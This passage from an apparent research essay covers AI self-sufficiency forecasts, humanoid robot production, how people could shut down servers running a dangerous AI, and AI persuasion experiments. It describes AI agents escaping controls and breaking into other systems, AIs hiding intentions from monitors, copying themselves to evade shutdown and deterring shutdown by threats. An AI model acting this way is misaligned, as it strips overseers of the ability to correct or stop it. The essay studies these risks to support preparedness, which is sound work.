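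Cotra's two medians are about two and a half years apart, but the wait between the milestones would probably be shorter. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and adding several such steps together pushes the later medians further back. In the Redwood essay, for example, the medians for research parity and for AI that outperforms top experts are about three and a half years apart, but the author expects the second milestone about one and three-quarter years after the first.

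Production adequacy comes closest to self-sufficiency, but an AI economy could reach it and still shrink. If it ran on 10 million chips and could make only 500,000 a year, old chips would fail faster than it could replace them. Production supremacy would go far beyond what self-sufficiency requires. Cotra thinks that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, so AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

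### Ten years or fifty

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks Cotra's forecast is much too early. In their 2026 Asterisk magazine debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never arrive.

Lee and Cotra disagree much less about AI's mental abilities. Lee wrote before the debate that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he thought it would lack bodies. If he is right about both, the vulnerable period could last for decades, unless AI gained control of society first. If Cotra's forecast is right, it might last only a few years.

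Lee's pessimism comes from years of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose robots carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects the robots needed too much engineering, repair and human help for a business with low profit margins. Waymo now has self-driving cars that work, but he still expects it to take years to replace most taxi drivers.

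Cotra expects the AI industry to move faster. In her newsletter, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the industry's adoption of AI by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough, because the industry is lightly regulated and already keen to automate itself. Low margins explain slow lunch deliveries better than they would explain slow chip production, because AI companies would pay a great deal for chips. Lee's better example is Waymo, because a driverless taxi was obviously valuable. By his account, Waymo's software already handled 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago, but the remaining 1 percent took much longer than people expected.

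### Hands, brains and breakdowns

Factories already make humanoid robots, but Cotra and Lee agree that these are not very useful yet. Cotra leans towards thinking the main problem is the AI controlling them rather than their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful.

Lee thinks robot bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions. Dancing looks difficult but is fairly easy for a robot, whereas picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record what human touch detects. If so, AI would lack the data to learn from, however clever it was. Others reply that robots could combine different sensors, much as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make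 up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

Lee also worries about durability. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions and heals when cut. Lee compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes are in some ways more sophisticated than birds, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Good replacements for the human body might likewise need a different kind of technology. Cotra accepts this possibility but thinks highly intelligent AI might find that technology, perhaps in the form of small, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

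Breakdowns matter more to a self-sufficient AI than to a company, because its robots would have to repair one another. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot works for 100 hours before it fails, and other robots need 40 hours of work to make the parts and repair it. The robots would spend 40 percent of their working time on repairs. If each repair took more than 100 hours of work, the robots could not keep themselves going, however many there were. To judge whether an AI could be self-sufficient, we therefore need to know how long its robots last and how much work they take to repair, as well as how many it has.

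### How fast robot production could grow

Cotra asked whether it would be reasonable to assume that robot production would keep doubling every year if it were already doing so and the robots were as good as human bodies. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth and falling costs are fairly predictable once they have started, but he did not think repairability was. He also expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with every important human characteristic to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

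In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They distrust the trend because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

The tightest limit identified on humanoid robot production is the supply of precision gear units, which sit between a motor and a joint and turn the motor's speed into force. A basic humanoid needs six units of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of that type a year, so existing suppliers could support at most 500,000 humanoids a year. Building a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China (6 to 9 at best) and two years or more in most Western countries, although an existing car plant can be converted in 6 to 10 months.

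Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

Making the 100 million robots at the lower end of Lee's range would take another ten years at a constant 10 million a year, or about three if production doubled every year. The whole process would then last 6 to 13 years from the end of 2027, so Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years looks somewhat slow for 100 million robots, though not for a billion. This comparison accepts Cotra's assumption that a useful robot will exist at the end of 2027, and also assumes that the robot lasts. Lee disputes these two points most.

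Growth could be slower if robots have more complex hands. The estimate assumes a fairly simple robot, but Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motorised moving parts) in each hand. If most makers followed Tesla, each robot could need three times as many gear units or more. Denain and Rivière doubt that this would slow early growth, because warehouse work doesn't need such hands and robots with good software can do precise work with simple grippers. They also assume that ordinary human managers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, which could eventually make growth much faster, as in Forethought's industrial explosion.

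### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even a large robot workforce would need *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

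Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, since automating the work would be profitable. She adds that AI might have become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee was unsure how profitable a fab without workers would be. It would save their salaries, but he doubted that it would make chips much faster, and he assumed that fabs had already automated most routine work. Cotra replied that the main gain would come from building more fabs, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can easily supply. Collier added that American efforts to build fabs keep running into a shortage of trained people. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but he suspected that they were hard to staff because the expertise is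 hard to pass on, which could also make them hard to automate.

His thought experiment is harsher than Cotra's scenario because it removes every expert overnight. If AI took over gradually, it could learn from people while they were still doing the work. This would help most with common, valuable tasks. A fault that occurs once a year in one machine provides few examples to learn from. Collier also pointed out that thousands of obscure suppliers have less reason than a fab to train AI on their work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. She notes that very broad training taught language models to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time, and she expects much the same for physical work.

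AI's recent record only partly supports Cotra's second answer, because AI still does best at work it can check quickly and cheaply. The systems described in Redwood Research's essay completed months of such work in software but used expensive resources badly. Learning to run a fab by trial and error would involve slow, costly tests.

### An AI economy with human hands

AI might keep itself running for a long time by relying on people who follow its instructions. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which people without special training wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's directions. This resembles the first stage of Forethought's industrial explosion. Lee thought such an arrangement would be possible in theory at least a decade before full self-sufficiency, though he hoped people would refuse to live that way.

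Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra suggested thousands, working alongside millions of robots and doing the leftover odd jobs, as people do in today's most automated factories. Lee's first guess was tens of millions. He later said he did not know whether it would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions, but that thousands would not be enough.

His reason is that jobs are spread all over the world, in mines, forests and crawl spaces and up telephone poles, and a robot might do 99 percent of a job and still need a person for the rest. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be at that mine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI economy has work for 10 million full-time workers and robots do 99 percent of it. The remaining work would occupy 100,000 people if they could all be in one place. If it is scattered over a million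 sites that each need someone nearby, the economy needs a million people, most of them idle most of the time.

Lee may be counting more work than an AI would need, because he has all of modern civilization in mind. An AI economy could stop making most of what people buy, although it would still have to feed its workers. But Collier found it difficult to separate the industries that support AI from the rest, since chips and power plants depend on thousands of products from other industries.

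The number of people AI depends on matters for takeover because a large workforce is hard to control. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. If it ever depended on only hundreds or thousands, a small group helping willingly or under threat could be enough to keep it running. AI Impacts' point about winning the cooperation of specialists around the world would then be much weaker.

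### What robots could do by late 2026

Humanoid production has grown quickly since 2025, though estimates vary. For the first half of 2026, one research firm counted 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide and another more than 22,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Even the lowest count is higher than Denain and Rivière's estimate for all of 2025.

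These counts don't measure how much useful work the robots do or how long they last. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September. It told the Global Times, in *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), that building a prototype, setting up supply chains and maintaining robots over the long term were "entirely separate challenges".

The best evidence of robots doing useful work comes from Google DeepMind, which announced a new model for controlling robots in November 2026. Carolina Parada, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), calls it the company's most capable. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and sorted them in the order the line needed them, with a 96 percent success rate. Google DeepMind did not disclose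 how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

If the 96 percent refers to single brackets, the robot would fill a container of 20 without a mistake only about 44 percent of the time, and somebody would have to correct the other containers. This fits Lee's description of people doing the last few percent. The trial covered only one task, and the published results do not include how often the robot broke down or who repaired it.

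Laboratory results give Cotra some support. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts, whereas the earlier model had never managed it. Success at moving a hanging mug to a table rose from 29 to 75 percent, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0 to 52 percent. If the robots were otherwise the same, the earlier model had been limiting what they could do.

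Robots with five-fingered hands were still unreliable at some tasks. In July, Google DeepMind tested an earlier model on an Apollo robot with such hands. The robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts but installed one in only 36 percent. It tied a rubbish bag in 44 percent of attempts and completed a ziplock task in 40 percent, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Robots with simple grippers succeeded in 74 to 90 percent of attempts at other tasks, including precise insertion. Because the tasks differed, these results can't show whether the hands or the software caused the failures.

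### What would change their minds

Collier asked both debaters what they would watch for over the next two or three years. For the robot route, Cotra wants one graph of how good robot hands are and another of how many humanoids factories make. She also wants to know whether $100 million would buy a great hand or whether nobody knows how to build one. If general-purpose robotics made no progress for a couple of years, she would push back her forecast for this route. Her overall forecast would change less, because she thinks a superintelligence might find a route that does not need humanoids.

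Lee would move his forecast earlier if humanoids improved faster than he expects in number, ability, cost and especially repairability. Cheap, reliable robots could do most jobs even with clumsy hands if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. The 2026 shipments are some of the evidence he asked for, but he would also need to see what the robots cost to keep running.

If robotics advanced rapidly but factories made few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people were still essential, because companies would be using specialised machines for 95 to 99 percent of a job and hiring people for the rest. Cotra would count any automation as progress if it took over more of the work of producing AI. She wants researchers to map that work from the mines to the data centers, estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and track how many people the AIs still need each year.

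## Whether people could shut the servers down in time

An AI that depends on human labour also depends on servers in buildings that people can enter. The servers stop at once if they lose power, and they soon overheat without cooling. An electrician could therefore stop an AI that no human could out-think, if sent to the right building while the AI was running nowhere else.

Whether people could shut the servers down in time depends mainly on what they know. They might know exactly where a dangerous AI is running, discover the danger only after it has spread to places they can't list, or never suspect it at all. Cutting the power would be most useful in the first case and no use in the last, since nobody would see a reason to do it.

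### Why large sites are vulnerable

A chip works quickly only on numbers in its own fast memory, so a model has to fit into the combined memory of the chips that run it. The 80-terabyte model that Shulman described to Patel would need 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which came out in 2025, has 288 gigabytes, so about 280 of those chips would be enough. Nvidia sells them in cabinets of 72, so the model would fit into four cabinets.

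A smaller model needs far less. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fit on four such chips. These figures are minimums, because a working system also needs memory for the data it is processing. Shulman noted that developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, but that the small model will not have all of the large one's abilities.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in the Brown University report *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that the sites able to run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those able to create it, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

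Even so, a few sites hold a great deal of the world's computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI found that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

A site of that size would be hard to hide. According to a magazine report reposted by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI has announced plans for facilities that would together need more than 30 gigawatts, more than New England has ever used at one time. Jesse Jenkins, who models energy systems at Princeton, told the magazine that such data centers are the largest single points of electricity consumption in history.

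This concentration means that even an incomplete shutdown could achieve a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI is running a million copies of itself, 99 percent of them at a few giant sites. If people closed those sites, 10,000 copies would remain. AIs that relied on their numbers, like those in Karnofsky's argument, would lose most of their advantage. A superintelligence might not need so many copies, and either kind of AI could multiply again if it found more chips.

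The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) treats the same concentration as a danger to the country. It warns that physical attacks, cyberattacks or grid failures at AI data centers could disrupt other infrastructure. It recommends that the US government designate these sites as critical infrastructure and set minimum security standards for them, and it says that computing needs spare capacity to continue through a disruption. These measures would help everyone who relies on AI, but they could also make a dangerous AI harder to stop, because a system that can keep running through an accidental outage can often keep running when people try to shut it down.

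### An AI on servers that people can find

Even in the simplest case, where a company wants to stop its own model, unplugging one machine is not enough because a powerful system runs on many at once, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Companies have therefore set up procedures for noticing and pausing dangerous behaviour.

At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the written reasoning of other AI systems and alerts staff if one seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI overhauled its procedures in 2026, after some of its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.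 It wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

The 30-minute rule is useful because it leads to a pause if people can't decide what to do, whereas in most of the scenarios described so far the AI would keep running.

A government can also stop a model quickly if its developer obeys. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains. The article summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. The order is much weaker evidence that a government could stop an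 AI its developer no longer controls, because the government did not have to find any servers or overcome any resistance.

#### Six steps from monitoring to cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues examine what American authorities could do in that harder case. They list the possible responses in order of escalation, ending with cutting the power, which they regard as the costliest and least precise.

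| Step | Who would act | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | People can revoke only the credentials they know about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies may be running on machines the developer does not control |
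| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and getting a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, operators of shared data centers | Many private companies would all have to act, under legal powers that are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI can use computers abroad |

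The last step matters only if the earlier ones have failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways that could happen: the developer might be unwilling to act, the developer might be unable to act, the AI might have compromised the systems people use to control it, or people might take too long to agree that they had lost control. A capable AI could cause all four, so they would not have to coincide by chance.

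The risk depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose each of four safeguards fails in one crisis out of five. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together in one crisis out of 625. If they always have the same cause, such as an AI that has deceived everyone involved, all four will fail together in one crisis out of five. Adding more safeguards helps much less in that situation, unless the new ones work in a different way. Cutting the power is attractive because a circuit breaker does not depend on the AI's software.

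Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a scenario in which the AI is far from superintelligent. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data center. Under the licence, the developer has no control over the adapted version or the hardware. Over several weeks, the AI gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting money from them. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The AI is still running in an identifiable building, so cutting the electricity could stop it.

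#### Why cutting the power might not work

Colgan and colleagues nonetheless conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this fast enough. They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. For example, the authorities might not be able to find the building where the AI is running. The building's own backup power could also keep it going, as it did for data centers in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. Legal and institutional uncertainties could delay or block the order too.

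Several outages in Virginia, the leading American region for AI data centers, show how well backup power works. After a fault on a high-voltage line in February 2025, about 40 data centers that used as much power as a million homes abruptly switched to backup generators, according to Awesome Capital's *Data center shutdowns spark grid stability fears* (2026). That summer, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centers it served ran on backup power for several days, Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

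In both cases the operators wanted their data centers to stay on. A cooperative operator, or police at the site with a court order, could turn off the generators as well as the grid supply, while a utility could cut only the grid supply. This is presumably why Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route to a shutdown and the grid "at best a weak backstop".

Cutting grid power may become even less useful for shutting servers down, because it can't stop data centers that aren't connected to the grid. Owens and Bazilian (2026), in *As data centers go off-grid, utilities face new cost and planning risks*, find that a meaningful share of new data center capacity could generate some or all of its own electricity by the end of the decade.

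Grid operators already plan to disconnect data centers for other reasons, so the physical act of disconnection is not the main difficulty. Starting in June 2027, PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid from Virginia to Illinois, will cut off data centers of 50 megawatts or more during power shortages, according to ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*. It will usually warn them between 30 minutes and a few days in advance, and it will pay them. The plan could give operators practice in reducing power on short notice, but data centers that lose grid power can switch to diesel generators.

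The law is less well prepared. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for a facility whose computers could suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order to disconnect it, but by then the AI might have copied itself elsewhere.

The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but they are mostly useful for keeping power flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the Department of Energy to order power plants or transmission lines to connect temporarily during a war or another emergency. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes how the department used this power for the Campbell power plant although regulators had already determined that customers did not need the plant. The order was unprecedented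 and led to lawsuits. It suggests that a determined government will stretch an emergency power, but using this one to disconnect customers, rather than to connect plants, would stretch it further.

Authority over data centers is also divided. Federal regulators oversee a data center's connection to the transmission system, while states control the terms on which it buys electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *PJM Tackling Data Center Demand Requires Federal, State Juggling*. In a crisis, officials could lose time working out who has the authority to act.

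These legal obstacles matter most for moderately dangerous systems. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that a government might quickly disregard the law in an emergency that threatened civilization. A president who believed that an AI was about to take over the country would probably send soldiers to the data center without waiting for a judge. The report is strong evidence that the United States is badly prepared for an intermediate crisis, but weaker evidence that people could not stop an AI whose danger was obvious. However, a dangerous AI might seem only moderately alarming while people could still easily stop it.

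### An AI that has spread

Colgan and colleagues exclude systems that could re-establish themselves elsewhere faster than people could detect them and order a shutdown. One way to write this condition is

*d* + *a* + *s* < *r*,

where *d* is the time people take to detect the danger, *a* is the time they take to agree on a shutdown and authorise it, *s* is the time they take to carry it out, and *r* is the time the AI would need to start running somewhere else. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is an attempt to keep *a* short. Going to court makes *a* longer, and backup generators make *s* longer.

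The memory a model needs affects the other side of the inequality. Far fewer organisations own 280 advanced chips than own four, so a very large model could run in fewer places and people would probably have longer to act. Better software that let smaller models do the same work would shrink *r*, even if people responded just as fast.

#### What officials did in RAND's exercises

RAND has studied how American officials might respond once an AI has spread. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each run, which was designed to last two hours, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the National Security Council and advised the president on what to do. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, most of whom took part in the fourth run.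 The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

The exercise begins with a cyberattack that nobody can explain. It affects autonomous vehicles, drones and robots as well as water and power systems, and it has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking control of factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

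Before this discovery, the participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China to help lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess could have ruined the response to the AI.

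Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted the government to be able to trace attacks and analyse AI models much faster. Many noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, so the government might need to arrange their help in advance.

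In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted the government could do it. They did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The government would need cooperation from the companies that make and operate the machines, and some of those companies are abroad. Some participants thought robots and vehicles would need physical shutdown switches in case their software was compromised. In two runs, participants worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

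Participants also worried about how the country would function during a shutdown, and wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. In one run, they pointed out that an AI that had spread so far would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials might be unable to coordinate any response. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that this would wreck equipment people needed for the recovery.

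We can't estimate from the exercises how likely people would be to win, because RAND wrote the AI's spread into the scenario and told participants about it only afterwards. The participants also had no prepared plan for RAND to test. Smith and colleagues designed the exercises to find out what officials would want to know and be able to do. The results are more useful for that purpose, since different groups repeatedly asked for the same things, above all a way to identify compromised systems, track them and shut them down. The participants thought that the United States had neither worked out a plan for doing this nor built the means to carry it out.

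#### Measures that would affect the whole world

Once they knew the opponent was an AI, all four groups wanted to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic weapons. Vermeer, who helped run the exercises, examined three global measures in a November 2025 RAND paper.

One option is an electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electronics over a wide area. It would affect the computers of hospitals, power companies and the people trying to respond, as well as the AI's. Another option is to shut down the internet. This could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate, but it would also severely disrupt services that society needs. Vermeer thinks a shutdown would probably not be fully effective, because the internet is spread across the world and has many redundant connections.

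The remaining option was a specialised AI that would hunt or otherwise counter the rogue one. This would be more precise, but it is speculative. The specialised AI might fail against a sophisticated opponent, and people might lose control of it too.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a rogue AI that has spread around the world, especially since they would work only under demanding assumptions. His analysis is preliminary and concerns the worst version of the problem. If each copy of an AI needed hundreds of advanced chips, it could not run on ordinary home computers, so people might do better to look for those chips than to disable whole networks. That would work only if someone had kept track of them.

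All three measures would also harm the people they were meant to protect. A government might hesitate to shut down the internet on uncertain evidence, and the delay would give the AI more time to spread. This is a strong reason to prefer measures that people can take early and reverse easily, such as pausing one model for a day.

### An AI that nobody suspects

Defenceless servers can still be safe if nobody sees a reason to shut them down, as in Shulman's Potemkin village. In the inequality, *d* could then last until the AI no longer needs the servers that people know about, and it would make no difference how quickly people could cut the power.

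A timely shutdown therefore depends heavily on monitoring. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced, Anthropic described how well its AI monitors detected 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. According to Axios, the monitors caught only eight of the attacks in every trial and 20 in none. They caught the other 12 in only some trials.

More monitoring of the same kind would help with those 12 attacks, because a monitor with an even chance of noticing something on each attempt will almost certainly notice it within ten. But more monitoring would probably not help with the 20 attacks that the monitors missed in every trial. Finding those would require a different method, such as better tools for examining a model's internals. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic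 has fixed.

Anthropic designed the simulated attacks as a test, so the results don't show how often a real system would escape notice. Even a poor monitor might eventually catch an AI that took many risks, but an AI that mostly did useful work would give monitors little to find. Outages and security breaches might also expose it by accident.

#### How much evidence would people need?

Suspicion alone would not lead to a shutdown. Let *C* be the harm from shutting the AI down and *L* the harm if a dangerous AI keeps running. If a shutdown would prevent all of *L*, a government minimising expected harm should act once the probability of danger exceeds *C*/*L*. If a shutdown would do a hundredth as much harm as the disaster, a probability above 1 percent would justify it. If hospitals, banks and the army had come to depend on the AI, a shutdown might do a fifth as much harm, and the government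 should then wait until the probability exceeded 20 percent.

People could therefore become less willing to switch an AI off even if it does nothing to protect itself. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay based on a meeting with British foreign policy officials, similarly describes being hard to switch off as a matter of how a system relates to society, and society's dependence on the system can be one cause. Participants in RAND's exercises also asked for estimates of the economic and social damage that their own emergency measures would do.

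People with the same evidence might also disagree about whether to shut the AI down because *C* differs between them. A company that would lose its main product in a shutdown has a much higher *C* than a neighbouring country that does not use the product. The fictional committee in *AI 2027* that votes to keep using Agent-4 counts losing ground to China as part of *C*. An AI could raise *C* further by threatening retaliation, as in Shulman's account of deterrence.

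Gradual measures could make the decision easier. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. Stopping one agent causes little disruption, so an operator could justify it on much weaker evidence than a general shutdown would require. MuleSoft designed the product for agents in ordinary business use, and the claim that an agent can't evade it comes from MuleSoft itself.

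### What people could prepare in advance

An earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Elika Somani, Anjay Friedman, Henry Wu and colleagues, argued that governments should treat loss of control as an emergency and prepare for it. Colgan and colleagues adopt its definition of loss of control. They think later policy proposals have focused too much on who should decide to stop a system and too little on how to carry out that decision.

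Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) note in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that American lawmakers want kill switches, but nobody has made clear who would use them, what they would shut off or when this would be justified. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall describes experts still considering what an emergency stop would involve. These questions remain open despite public concern. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in its development.

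The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that Representative Ted Lieu helped introduce, would require technology companies to build a kill switch into their AI systems. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the idea. One legitimate worry is that a switch able to stop many important systems at once would attract criminals and hostile states. That is a reason to protect the switch well and let operators stop systems separately, but people would still need some way to stop them.

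A national switch would also work only within that country's borders. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for one in September 2026. Britain could order data centers on its own territory to close, but not American ones. The United States could close more of the world's largest sites, but it could not order the closure of foreign data centers running copies of the AI.

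Another proposal would build the limit into the chips. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested that advanced AI chips should run only while they have a valid licence. Chips now normally run until somebody stops them, but these would stop unless somebody renewed their licences, so delay or disagreement would lead to a shutdown instead of preventing one. According to Axios, versions of the technology already exist, but engineers would have to make them much more secure, and countries with access to advanced chips would need to coordinate to ensure that all such chips included the technology. Whoever issued the licences would also have great power over everyone who used AI.

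Shulman thinks the concentration of chip production is useful mainly because it gives governments a chance to regulate AI before a crisis. He expects it to be less useful afterwards, particularly if AI systems have hidden their intentions and the world's factories are already building what those systems need. On this view, people need to take advantage of the small number of chip makers and giant data centers while they still control both.

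Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explain what such preparation might involve in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). They want governments to build the capacity for a coordinated halt before they need it. This would include tracking AI chips, gathering them in data centers that inspectors can monitor, and controlling the production of new ones. Governments would then have a list of places to switch off, which the participants in RAND's exercises lacked.

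A shutdown would also have to last. Switching off a server doesn't erase the weights stored on it, and anyone who kept a copy could start the model again on other chips. A company might do so because it believed the alarm had been false or feared that a competitor would restart first. Rival governments would need a way to check that each other's chips were still off, and they could agree on one much more easily before an emergency. Participants in all four RAND exercises wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, set up before the crisis began.

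## What tests and incidents show about AI influence over people and networks

As long as people can switch off its servers, an AI has to get what it needs by talking to people, entering their computers or earning money. Researchers tested AI systems on all three in 2026, and several companies reported that AI agents had accessed real computers without permission. Shulman and Karnofsky had far less such evidence when they described how an AI might gain leverage over the outside world.

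### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it in an online text chat with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The table shows how far their opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with those of people who chatted about something unrelated.

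| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 online workers who had done best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had the skill, preparation and incentive to win. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

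The AI won mainly because it wrote more and faster. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut the checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

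Shulman assumed this kind of advantage, which comes more from AI's speed and quantity than from deep insight into the human mind. It would probably matter less with a government leader who could take a week to decide and ask advisers to check the claims.

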